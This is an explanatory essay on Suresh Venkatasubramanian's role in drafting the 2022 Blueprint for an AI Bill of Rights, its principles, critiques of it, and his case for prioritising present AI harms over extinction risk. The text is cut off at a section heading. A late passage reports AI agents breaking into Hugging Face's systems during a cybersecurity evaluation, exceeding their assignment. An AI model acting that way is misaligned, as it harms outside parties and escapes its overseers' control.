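# Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and rights-based AI policy

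## Who Venkatasubramanian is and how the Blueprint was written

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a non-binding, 73-page document published on 4 October 2022 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. It sets out five protections that people should have when an automated system makes or aids a decision about them, such as whether they get a job interview or a mortgage. During 15 months at OSTP, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of computer science and data science at Brown University, was one of several people who helped write it. He also argues more broadly that governments should base AI policy on the harm these systems already do to people rather than on the risk of human extinction, and his argument rests on much the same reasoning as the Blueprint.

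### From fairness research to Washington

Venkatasubramanian came to policy from computer science. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1999 and worked first on computational geometry, the study of algorithms for shapes and distances, and later on data privacy. At the University of Utah he turned to algorithmic fairness, the study of how to detect and reduce unequal outcomes when software makes or guides decisions about people. He said in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022) that he had been studying such questions for almost a decade by the time the Blueprint came out.

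Venkatasubramanian's early work includes *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), in which he and four co-authors tried to turn a doctrine of American discrimination law into a test that a computer can run. Under the doctrine, a procedure has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but produces widely different outcomes for different groups. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court stopped a company from choosing workers by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas. Both tracked race closely, though the company's rules did not mention race. Disparate impact is not automatically illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity.

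To measure disparate impact, the paper uses the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under this rule, a selection process has disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's is 0.8 or less. If 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants get the job, the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold.

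Software makes this harder to police, because a company may refuse to disclose its algorithm or may be unable to explain it in court. Feldman and colleagues proposed examining the data the algorithm uses instead of the algorithm itself. Their test is whether anyone can predict applicants' sex from everything else the employer knows about them. If nobody can, no algorithm using those data can distinguish men from women. If somebody can, something in the data, such as a school or a gap in employment, is acting as a proxy for sex.

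They scored the prediction by its balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of men mistaken for women and the share of women mistaken for men. Blind guessing gives a rate of 1/2. They then proved that a data set allows disparate impact exactly when someone can predict the protected trait with a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8 or less, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets selected. In the hiring example β is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.4625. Guessing that everyone hired is a man and everyone rejected is a woman misclassifies 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The average is 0.35, which is below the threshold, so the data fail the test.

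The paper also offers a repair, which alters the other attributes until the protected trait can no longer be inferred from them, while keeping as much of the useful information as possible. A partial repair trades some fairness for accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the repair assumes an employer acting in good faith, that the method compares only two groups at a time, and that the guarantee weakens as β falls towards zero. It also notes that a company under investigation could exploit this last limit by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them.

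Much of this reappeared in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which says designers of automated systems should test for disparities between groups and guard against proxies for demographic traits. Venkatasubramanian may not have written that passage, because Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College and his co-author on the 2014 paper, was also at OSTP. Friedler (2025) lists a dozen peer-reviewed papers with him between 2015 and the spring of 2021 in her curriculum vitae, including work on how predictive policing can create a feedback loop through its own records. Both were also founders of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

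Outside the university, he sat on the board of the Utah branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) from 2017 to 2021, according to *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, a faculty biography from Brown's Center for Human Rights and Humanitarian Studies. He also served on a Utah state commission on privacy and discrimination, and on research councils that advised New York City on its "Failure to Appear Tool" and advised a Pennsylvania court district. In these settings a score could affect someone's liberty, and the people using it had usually not built it.

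### An office that can only advise

Congress created OSTP in 1976. Its staff advise the president on science and technology, coordinate science policy across federal agencies and help the White House budget office review research spending. They have no power to regulate anyone. "We don't make laws. We don't make regulations," Venkatasubramanian told the journalist Justin Hendrix a week after the Blueprint's release (Hendrix 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*). He said OSTP staff could not meet with the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers in the room throughout.

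The legal disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page follows from this. In it, OSTP described the document as a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and gives nobody a right to enforce in court. Any effect the Blueprint had would depend on agencies that chose to use it, legislators who copied it, and companies that found it convenient. That partly explains why the drafters spent so long consulting, and why they did so much of it inside the government.

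### The drafting, May 2021 to October 2022

Venkatasubramanian joined OSTP in May 2021 as assistant director for science and justice. Friedler followed in July as assistant director for data and democracy. She was the first person at the office with a job title specifically about data and democracy, according to Swarthmore College's *Sorelle Friedler ’04 Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Her curriculum vitae lists grants of $185,000 from the Ford Foundation and $189,000 from the MacArthur Foundation to support her work there.

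The project became public on 8 October 2021, when OSTP's director, the biologist Eric Lander, and his deputy for science and society, Alondra Nelson, published an opinion piece in the magazine *Wired*. Lander and Nelson (2021), in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, compared the task to the original Bill of Rights, which Americans adopted to guard against the government they had just created. They floated four possible rights:

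- to know when and how AI is influencing a decision that affects one's civil rights;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community;
- to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

They also suggested that the federal government could refuse to buy products that failed the standard or require its contractors to meet it, or that Congress could pass new laws. Axios' *White House science advisers call for an "AI Bill of Rights"* (2021) treated the piece as the start of a fact-finding mission. Lander went further at a Stanford conference that autumn, presenting the bill of rights as a basis for regulation and legislation (TechTarget, 2021), although his office could neither regulate nor legislate. The drafters argued about the name, and Venkatasubramanian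 later admitted drily to "one or two discussions about the title".

On the day of the op-ed, OSTP also issued a formal request for information on biometrics, meaning technologies that identify people, or guess their state of mind, from their bodies and behaviour. *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) lists Venkatasubramanian as the contact person, making this the part of the process most clearly tied to him. Public debate until then had largely been about police use of facial recognition. OSTP's request was broader, covering voice analysis that screens job applicants, software that watches students during online exams, and keystroke patterns that might reveal a medical condition. It sought evidence on whether such tools work, how their error rates differ between groups, what harm and good they do, and who oversees them.

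Some respondents objected to the breadth of OSTP's definition of biometrics and complained that OSTP had ignored the field's own definition. Venkatasubramanian was unmoved. He thinks people fight over definitions because they have a stake in what those definitions cover. The team took the same position on AI itself, and defined the Blueprint's scope by a system's effect on people instead of by its technology.

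Hearings followed quickly. OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) lists two online listening sessions on biometrics, on 18 and 29 November, and six public panels between 15 and 23 November, each with an outside co-host such as the Mozilla Foundation or the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The panels covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. Some panels included both company executives and advocates. The chief executive of ID.me, which sells identity checks, sat with a legal aid lawyer from Philadelphia, and the equal opportunity panel had the head of a hiring-software firm and a floor captain from a tenants' association.

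OSTP received 130 written responses on biometrics by the deadline of 15 January 2022, and more than 300 people attended the two listening sessions, according to *Listening to the American People*, OSTP's official record of the consultation. The respondents included Clearview AI, Palantir, Microsoft, the Teamsters union, the ACLU and a group of state attorneys general. Opinions varied widely on when and where to use the technology, and privacy was one of the common concerns, according to a synopsis commissioned by OSTP and published by IDA, a non-profit research organisation. OSTP staff also met more than fifty companies and advocacy groups, though OSTP says some of those meetings provided general background and were not about the Blueprint.

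The Blueprint's basic idea predates the consultation, since the op-ed had already proposed four rights and all four have recognisable descendants in the final text. The op-ed did not include a right to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead. Panellists asked for this in the sessions on equal opportunity and on social welfare, and it became part of the fifth principle. This is the clearest case of the drafters adding something speakers had asked for, though OSTP may have arrived at it by another route. According to Friedler, people at every level also told OSTP that they needed practical help in building protections, and the drafters responded with the technical companion, the long second part of the document, which gives examples and concrete steps.

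The conversations inside government are harder to follow because they left no comparable public record. The fullest account is the one Venkatasubramanian gave Hendrix. He said that agencies were in constant contact with OSTP, and that the drafters would take a piece of the text to an agency and check whether it made sense for whatever that agency was working on. He called this "dogfooding", the Google term for testing one's own product. The work was slow because even in a single area such as hiring, the Department of Labor and the EEOC each have authority over different parts of the process and hand off to one another. It also took time to make everyone in the government comfortable with the wording. He presented these trials only as initial checks, not as proof that the advice would work in every sector.

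His appointment ended on 15 August 2022, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science*. That was seven weeks before the Blueprint's release, and he returned to Washington on 4 October for the White House ceremony.

### Who did what

OSTP published the Blueprint under its own name and listed no individual authors. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) signed the statement released with it, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and wrote that "we led a year-long process to develop this framework". Ami Fields-Meyer was chief of staff of OSTP's Science and Society Division, which Nelson headed. Venkatasubramanian had left by then and did not sign the statement.

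Nelson has the best claim to credit for the overall vision. She announced the project with Lander, was the senior official on it at the end, and was the guest on an April 2023 podcast episode about the Blueprint, *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* (2023). Friedler's part was at least as central as Venkatasubramanian's. In the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the moderator introduced her as the person who develops and leads the White House's policy on automated systems and society, including the Blueprint. Her Tech Policy Press biography, *Sorelle Friedler*, describes her too as a co-author.

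Sources describe Venkatasubramanian's role differently. Brown's announcement describes him as an adviser who helped develop the document. Data & Society, a research institute on whose board he sits, lists him as a co-author on its page *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, and the Computing Community Consortium's *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article for His Role* (2023) also describes him as one. He spoke to Hendrix of "a whole team of us". None of these accounts identifies who wrote which parts. We can say with some confidence that he was there from before the public launch until shortly before publication, ran the biometrics inquiry or at least was responsible for it, and took part in the negotiations with agencies. It is fair to call him a "co-author", but not "the author" or "the architect".

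### Back at Brown

Venkatasubramanian had joined Brown's faculty in 2021, the year he went to Washington, so in some ways his work at Brown began when he returned in the autumn of 2022 with a plan for a research centre. He told the student newspaper that computer scientists had used their design skills for a narrow set of concerns, such as making things run faster, and that he wanted them to design for the benefit of society. Leah Rosenbloom, a doctoral student who helped him set up the centre, described it more bluntly as resistance to technology that exists to make money and to help governments control people.

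Venkatasubramanian directs the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), part of Brown's Data Science Institute. It celebrated its first anniversary in April 2025 (CNTR, 2025). According to *Putting People First* (Polhemus, 2025), by January 2025 it had more than two dozen affiliated faculty, researchers and students, with projects on evaluating large language models in their social setting, governing genetic data and assessing proposed AI laws.

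## What the Blueprint asks for and where it falls short

The Blueprint covers automated systems that have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy defined automated systems broadly, including any software or process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes web hosting, data storage and other "passive computing infrastructure". An appendix gives examples of covered systems, including hiring algorithms, tenant screening, plagiarism detectors, ankle monitors and electricity grid controls.

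Despite its title, the Blueprint's test for which systems it covers does not depend on whether they use AI. It would cover a spreadsheet formula that decides who gets a housing benefit, but probably not a neural network that sharpens holiday photos.

### Why the drafters did not define AI

Venkatasubramanian distrusted definitions of AI, as he did definitions of biometrics, because people with a stake in them will bend them. He told Hendrix that researchers once avoided the label "AI" and called their work computer vision or machine learning, but companies now want the label. Whether logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, counts as AI can depend on whether someone is selling it or would rather not discuss it. Hendrix asked whether government agencies could avoid questions about their AI by classifying a system as something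 else, and Venkatasubramanian replied, "Yes. Absolutely." He thinks the government should ask who is being hurt and whose rights are affected.

Alex Engler, the other guest and a Brookings Institution fellow, added that many of the models that matter most to people are quite simple. A lender could plausibly deny that the decision tree behind its car loans is AI.

The European Union, by contrast, chose to define AI. Its lawmakers were still arguing over a definition for their AI Act in October 2022, when Venkatasubramanian called the attempt a "big mistake" that would tie them in knots. The Act they adopted in 2024 defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It then classifies those systems by use and puts most hiring software in its high-risk class. Impact therefore matters under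 the Act too, but only for systems that meet the definition. The Act and the Blueprint differ most over simple software, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

The Blueprint's test is also vague, since OSTP never said how much impact is "meaningful". Companies that can no longer argue about whether their product is AI can instead argue about whether its impact is meaningful. This vagueness is tolerable in a white paper, but if a legislature copied the test into law, judges would have to settle the question case by case.

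### The five principles, applied to one employer

Most of the document is the technical companion, "From Principles to Practice". For each principle, it explains the problem, lists what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of laws or practices that already do something similar.

Suppose an employer receives 200 job applications, half from men and half from women, and buys software that scores CVs and discards the weaker ones before a recruiter sees them. The software is clearly within the Blueprint's scope because it aids a decision that affects access to employment. It passes 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women, so the women's pass rate is 0.67 times the men's. That is below the 0.8 threshold in the EEOC's four-fifths (80%) rule. To reach the threshold, 48 women would have had to pass.

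Venkatasubramanian summed up the first principle, safe and effective systems, as "Technology should work." As one example of technology that did not, OSTP cites a model for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, but it performed worse than its designer claimed and overwhelmed staff with false alerts. Under this principle, our employer and its vendor should consult the people the filter will affect, record their concerns, and test the filter in conditions close to real use. They should compare it with the recruiters it replaces, and it should perform at least as well as they did for as long as it runs. They should also write down why each piece of data belongs in the system, and a historical link with the outcome is not enough by itself. If the filter marks people down for gaps in employment, they have to explain why a gap makes someone a worse employee.

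After launch, they should keep checking the filter's predictions against what happens. This is difficult in hiring because the employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Someone senior enough to withdraw the filter should be responsible for it, and outside evaluators should be able to examine it. The employer should publish regular reports that include error rates for each demographic group.

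The 0.67 ratio matters most under the second principle, algorithmic discrimination protections. OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as *unjustified* different treatment or impact, so the ratio alone is not enough to determine whether the filter discriminates. The employer should test whether any attribute in the data correlates with sex. If employment gaps are a proxy for sex, it should remove them or at least make sure they do not carry undue weight. It should also compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If a disparity remains, the employer should document it and justify continuing to use the filter, or reconsider using it. The employer should record all of this in an algorithmic impact assessment and make the assessment public whenever possible.

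OSTP set no numerical threshold. It asked for a broad set of measures, including parity between groups and calibration (a given score predicts the same thing for men as for women). These measures can conflict, and the companion has no rule for choosing between them. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 and well-calibrated scores could cite the companion to argue that its filter is fair, and a rejected applicant could cite it to argue the opposite.

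Employment is one of the Blueprint's "sensitive domains", so the third principle, data privacy, applies in its strictest form. The employer should collect only the data it needs, decide when to delete it, and not sell it. Consent should cover a specific use, period and recipient, and OSTP considered the usual page of terms and conditions inadequate. Applicants should be able to see and correct their data, and to withdraw it even from models trained on it. Withdrawing data from a trained model is hard because the model does not keep each person's data in a place where an engineer can delete it. The employer should report on request what data it holds about an applicant, how it uses that data and who has access to it.

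This principle is in tension with the previous one, because calculating the ratio requires knowing which applicants are women. To address this, OSTP proposed keeping demographic data separate from the data the system uses and, in some cases, testing only a sample.

The fourth principle is notice and explanation. OSTP described a lawyer whose client, an older person with disabilities, had lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer learned that the state had adopted a new algorithm only when a witness mentioned it in court. In our example, applicants should know in advance that software will sort their CVs, and who built it. A rejected applicant should get an explanation with the decision or soon after. It has to give the actual reasons for the decision, so a letter about the high standard of applications would not be enough.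 The employer should also document how it checked that its notices are clear and its explanations accurate. Even a good explanation would cover only the applicant's own case. Calculating the ratio requires counting all 200 applications, so she depends on the employer to publish it.

Under the fifth principle (human alternatives, consideration and fallback), she could, "where appropriate", ask for a recruiter to read her CV instead, or she could appeal after a rejection. If the recruiter overrules the filter, the employer should apply the new decision throughout the system and take steps to prevent the same error. Staff need training against automation bias, the habit of deferring to a computer. OSTP's example is a patient who went without pain relief because hospital software had mixed up her medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override it. The employer should publish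 how many people ask for a human and how long they wait. In sensitive domains, a person should also consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect. However, OSTP's examples are sentencing and medical care, and it is unclear whether rejecting a job application counts.

If the employer does none of this, it faces no consequences under the Blueprint, because no agency checks compliance and applicants cannot sue under it. Existing law still applies, so a ratio of 0.67 could support a discrimination claim, which the employer could answer by arguing business necessity. Disability law may also entitle some applicants to a human alternative. But federal discrimination law does not generally require an employer to publish an impact assessment or let every applicant opt out of a filter.

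Engler told Hendrix that the EEOC can act against companies that use hiring software but not against the companies that sell it. As a partial workaround, Venkatasubramanian pointed out that a Department of Labor office can issue hiring guidelines to firms with federal contracts. If the employer has no such contract, the vendor can keep selling the same filter to other firms.

### A bill of rights without enforcement

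The most common criticism in October 2022 was that the document did not live up to its name. According to Hendrix's summary, Khari Johnson's article in *Wired* complained that it was non-binding, was aimed at the federal government and left out the large technology companies. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* made a similar point about enforcement. A scholarly comment, *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023), called the document "much less ambitious" than the bill of rights OSTP had set out to write, and argued that it would not affect the private sector without legislation. Even Engler, who liked the document, thought the title was probably a "communications error".

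Venkatasubramanian accepted these facts but disagreed with the conclusion. He told Hendrix that OSTP could not regulate, and that the document might never have appeared if the team had insisted on a law. "This is a start," he said. "This is not the end." He wanted agencies to turn the principles into guidance and hoped state legislators would put them into their bills. OSTP similarly called the agencies' first commitments "only a down payment" in its launch statement.

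Engler made the fuller defence in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*. He argued that critics who called the principles "toothless" overlooked the agencies, which were always going to be responsible for enforcement. Several had already started. The EEOC had issued guidance on hiring software and disability, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that lenders must explain why they refused credit even when an algorithm made the decision. The housing department was leading work on property valuation, including automated models that make larger errors in predominantly Black neighbourhoods.

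He preferred this to the EU's attempt to write consistent rules for everything from elevators to mortgages, because an agency can deal with the algorithm and the people around it together. The housing plan covers human appraisers as well as software. Senior officials expected enforcement to develop sector by sector too, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022).

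That plan's weakness was that nobody had to take part, and Engler documented the gaps. The Blueprint opposes continuous surveillance at work, but the Department of Labor's only related project concerned the surveillance of workers trying to organise unions. The Department of Education was behind. When a Trump-era order required agencies to catalogue their own uses of AI, the official guidance required answers to only three questions (department, system name and description), and almost all agencies answered only those. The Blueprint contained no clear plan for the White House to follow up with agencies that fell behind. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's Blueprint* describes a December 2022 event where participants also asked whether agencies had the resources to do the work.

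Venkatasubramanian's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks OSTP should have written binding rules, but a weaker one to the complaint about the title, because people generally understand a bill of rights as something they can invoke against those in power. According to its second page, they cannot invoke the Blueprint that way.

### The exceptions for police and national security

A more specific problem is that OSTP wrote on the same page that the principles "are not intended to, and do not, prohibit or limit any lawful activity" by government agencies, including "law enforcement, national security, or intelligence activities". For police work, notice to the people affected "may not be appropriate, or may need to be adjusted". National security and defence "require alternative, compatible safeguards through existing policies", such as the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which the Blueprint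 can inform "where feasible".

Upturn, a research and advocacy group, worried that this put police and security agencies under "a different, softer set of rules and principles", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. Engler wrote in Lawfare that the non-binding principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". He noted that no law enforcement representative spoke at the launch, and thought police agencies might need "more than a polite suggestion from OSTP".

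The exceptions fit poorly with the rest of the document. The appendix lists predictive policing, licence plate readers and real-time facial recognition as systems the Blueprint should cover, and the companion uses a secret police watch list to show why people need explanations. Venkatasubramanian acknowledged the problem, telling Hendrix that there was "very little governance" of investigative tools, such as software that picks out one person's DNA from a mixture, because police often use them well before a case reaches court.

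OSTP defends the exceptions on the grounds that these agencies remain subject to the courts and to existing privacy and civil liberties oversight. That is true, and because the Blueprint is not binding, the exceptions removed no legal protection. They are more likely to do damage later, because the drafters wanted others to copy the text into binding rules, and anyone who copied it faithfully would copy the exceptions too.

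### The objections from business

Business groups, by contrast, worried that the Blueprint would be enforced. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* warned that the definition of automated systems was so broad that it could cover basic computing. That description is fair, but it overlooks the second half of the scope test, which excludes software with no meaningful effect on anyone.

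The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then made a fuller set of complaints in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022). It objected that the process had not been open enough, and that OSTP's only formal request for information had been about biometrics. The second point is correct, though OSTP had also held public panels on much wider subjects. The Chamber also thought OSTP had confused data privacy with AI.

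The Chamber's best point was that there were no agreed standards for auditing an AI system. Two auditors carrying out the independent evaluation the Blueprint calls for could therefore examine our employer's filter and reach different verdicts. OSTP partly conceded this by describing its expectations as a basis for technical standards that others still had to develop. But the Chamber weakened its case by objecting to "unfiltered access to the full system" for journalists and auditors. It assembled that quotation from separate sentences and left out OSTP's condition that access must respect privacy, security and intellectual property law.

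Others thought the Blueprint was unnecessary. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, called it "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights" in a statement quoted in ITIF's *6 Reactions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights* (2022). He said that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply to companies that use AI. NetChoice's *Trump Green-Lit American AI Innovation. Biden Throws Up Roadblocks* makes a similar argument. OSTP agreed that existing law covers some of the protections, but said that others would need new laws or policies. The example of the invented employer supports OSTP's position, because existing law deals with the ratio but leaves most of the other expectations optional.

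Some critics also disliked the tone. One, Sengupta, complained in ITPro's *Can the AI Bill of Rights shape global AI regulation?* that the document came "from a place of fear". The companion's long list of harms is grim, but the foreword praises software that predicts storms and finds disease, and Venkatasubramanian compared the safeguards to seat belts.

The economic argument is more serious. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made it to a Senate committee in *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), which does not mention the Blueprint but bears directly on it. He argued that policy should judge an algorithm by what it does, not how it works inside, and that demanding perfect transparency before launch would stifle innovation with paperwork. The first point is surprisingly close to Venkatasubramanian's own view that impact is what counts.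 But Thierer would mostly let companies launch and then apply existing law, while the Blueprint expects them to look for harm first, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a filter may never find out.

Thierer has a point about the paperwork. An employer that followed the companion in full would have to report under all five principles and write an extra privacy report because hiring is a sensitive domain. The Blueprint says safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, which should spare a small firm some of this reporting, but it does not say which parts the firm could skip.

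By the following summer, the argument had shifted to whether the government should make the principles compulsory. Civil society groups wrote to President Biden on 3 August 2023, stressing the federal government's influence as an employer and a buyer of technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the proposed requirements overly burdensome and hard to enforce without guidance on implementation, according to Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023). Two weeks later it filed freedom of information requests about the administration's use of the Blueprint. In *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), the Chamber objected that OSTP itself had called the document a white paper and not government policy.

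## His case for putting present harms first, and the replies

Business groups thought the Blueprint asked for too much. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian was also arguing with people who wanted the federal government to prepare for existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. He feared they would distract lawmakers from the harm AI was already doing. In two appearances before senators and an interview with Politico, he gave four reasons for his position: the evidence for catastrophe is thin, Congress has little attention to spare, the proposed remedy would protect the largest AI companies, and the money behind the campaign is partly hidden.

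### The Senate hearing of March 2023

On 8 March 2023 he testified to the Senate's homeland security committee with Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Jason Matheny, head of RAND, which runs research centres for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

In his written testimony, *Hearing on AI* (2023), Venkatasubramanian listed failures of systems already in use. Cameras in a company's delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses. Another system led the tax authority to audit Black taxpayers more often than others. A third denied people benefits because of data entry errors, which nobody found until someone forced an explanation of how the system worked.

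He asked Congress to require companies and government to adopt protections much like the Blueprint's, including independent testing before and after deployment. He suggested that the Federal Trade Commission oversee companies, and that the White House budget office and the National AI Initiative Office oversee federal agencies.

Most of Matheny's eight requests in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) were about security. He wanted the government to follow AI's effect on cyberattacks, spend more on defences against engineered diseases, and consider tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He told the senators that software-writing models might give many more people the hacking abilities that only states then had. Venkatasubramanian passed a senator's question about AI and cyber defence to Matheny, saying Matheny knew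 much more about it.

They differed most clearly over the last question, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-like abilities across the board. "AGI does not keep me up at night," Venkatasubramanian replied, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He worried about people going to jail because of a software error. He was betting that more powerful systems would do the same kinds of harm as existing ones, so rules written for today's systems would adapt to them. Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was, but that outside audits and hardware tracking made sense either way.

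Still, Matheny and Venkatasubramanian both wanted someone other than the developer to check AI systems, and the government to use its buying power to raise standards. Matheny also said any regulatory framework should weigh civil liberties. One practical disagreement was over openness. Matheny urged caution about releasing language models that others could misuse. That autumn, Venkatasubramanian argued that letting everyone test AI systems makes them safer.

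### How good the evidence is

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the influence of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker concerned about AI catastrophe. Venkatasubramanian told its reporter that the focus on catastrophe was "speculative science" fiction bordering on "fearmongering". He wanted to know what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true, and how certain anyone was.

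Those are reasonable questions, and nobody has a precise answer to the second. In 2023, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a public warning about extinction. She told Fortune (2026) that the probability is "not zero" and that anything more specific would be a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, puts it at 10% to 20%.

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch developed the objection further in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* (2025). They say they take long-term risks seriously but point out that the probabilities are experts' opinions, not observed frequencies. Even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs every present concern, including human rights, once it is multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people.

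This is a good objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. But people can worry about extinction without counting future generations. A 0.1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive now means eight million expected deaths. The harder problem is that nobody can show that 0.1% is the right figure, or say how much a particular law would reduce it.

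Uncertainty doesn't prove Venkatasubramanian right either, because a probability that nobody can estimate might be high. The Blueprint itself expects companies to look for possible harms before launch. His advantage is that he can point to actual victims. Givens told the same hearing that a Michigan system had wrongly classified up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent, driving some people into bankruptcy.

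In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. AI agents have therefore already acted outside their limits and harmed outsiders, and by November a Harvard Law School forum was discussing how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). The break-in doesn't show that extinction is likely, since hacking a company is very far from wiping out humanity or permanently escaping human control.

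The incident counts against his bet that new systems would do the same kinds of harm as old ones. A biased hiring filter does its assigned job badly, but these agents went beyond their assignment and attacked an outside company. The damage also happened during a test, and the tests he proposed were mainly meant to catch problems before people used a system. He could fairly reply that the case for independent oversight is now stronger.

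Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a more moderate argument for putting present harms first. It recommended spending most of the available time and money on urgent harms, while accepting that AI developers would eventually have to deal with existential risk. It argued that there was "plenty of time", partly because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research.

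That reason is out of date. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and Anthropic has called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. One can still argue that present harms deserve more resources, but not on the grounds that the other problem can wait. In September 2026 Brookings itself published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, in which its scholars discuss AI's risks and the regulation needed to prevent them.

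### Whether Congress gets only "one shot"

Venkatasubramanian's second premise, which doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, is that Congress might act on AI only once. He told Politico that Congress has a very short attention span for technology, "and if you only have one shot, what do you do?" If he was right, time spent on distant catastrophe would leave less time for people whom existing systems were hurting.

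Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as AI's other effects. The March hearing partly supports his view. In an hour and a half, the witnesses covered biased hiring, cancer scans, engineered diseases and election deepfakes, and AGI came up only at the end. Congress can also lose focus for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. The hearing opened with a long quarrel over whether the psychologist Jordan Peterson could testify by video, and Senator Ron Johnson announced that no Republicans would attend.

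Venkatasubramanian also complained of a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about". But the best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety statement that Ibrahim signed, called for making extinction risk a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Some people do hold the stronger view. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

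Müller and Spielkamp make a related point in reply to people who say we can work on both present harms and extinction risk. They think the two kinds of work could in theory help each other, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks extinction first. Their objection applies to someone who wants extinction risk to override everything else, but not to Hiday, who defended work on both.

The best direct evidence about distraction concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who encounter apocalyptic warnings remain concerned about present threats. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, and they consistently gave priority to problems such as bias, misinformation and job loss. This is strong evidence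 that worry about one kind of harm does not automatically displace worry about the other. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where a committee chair has to choose which bill to take up.

Later events offer a rough test of the premise, though the change of administration also altered much else. Brookings noted that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, and by March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described public talk of extinction as having faded. If that talk had been the main obstacle, Congress should then have found it easier to pass the kind of law Venkatasubramanian wanted. Yet in mid-2026 Transformer doubted that even the best AI bill to date, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would get far. Congress was still considering AI bills three years after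 he spoke of one shot, so it had not lost interest, and getting a bill passed looks like the bigger problem.

### Who would gain from licensing

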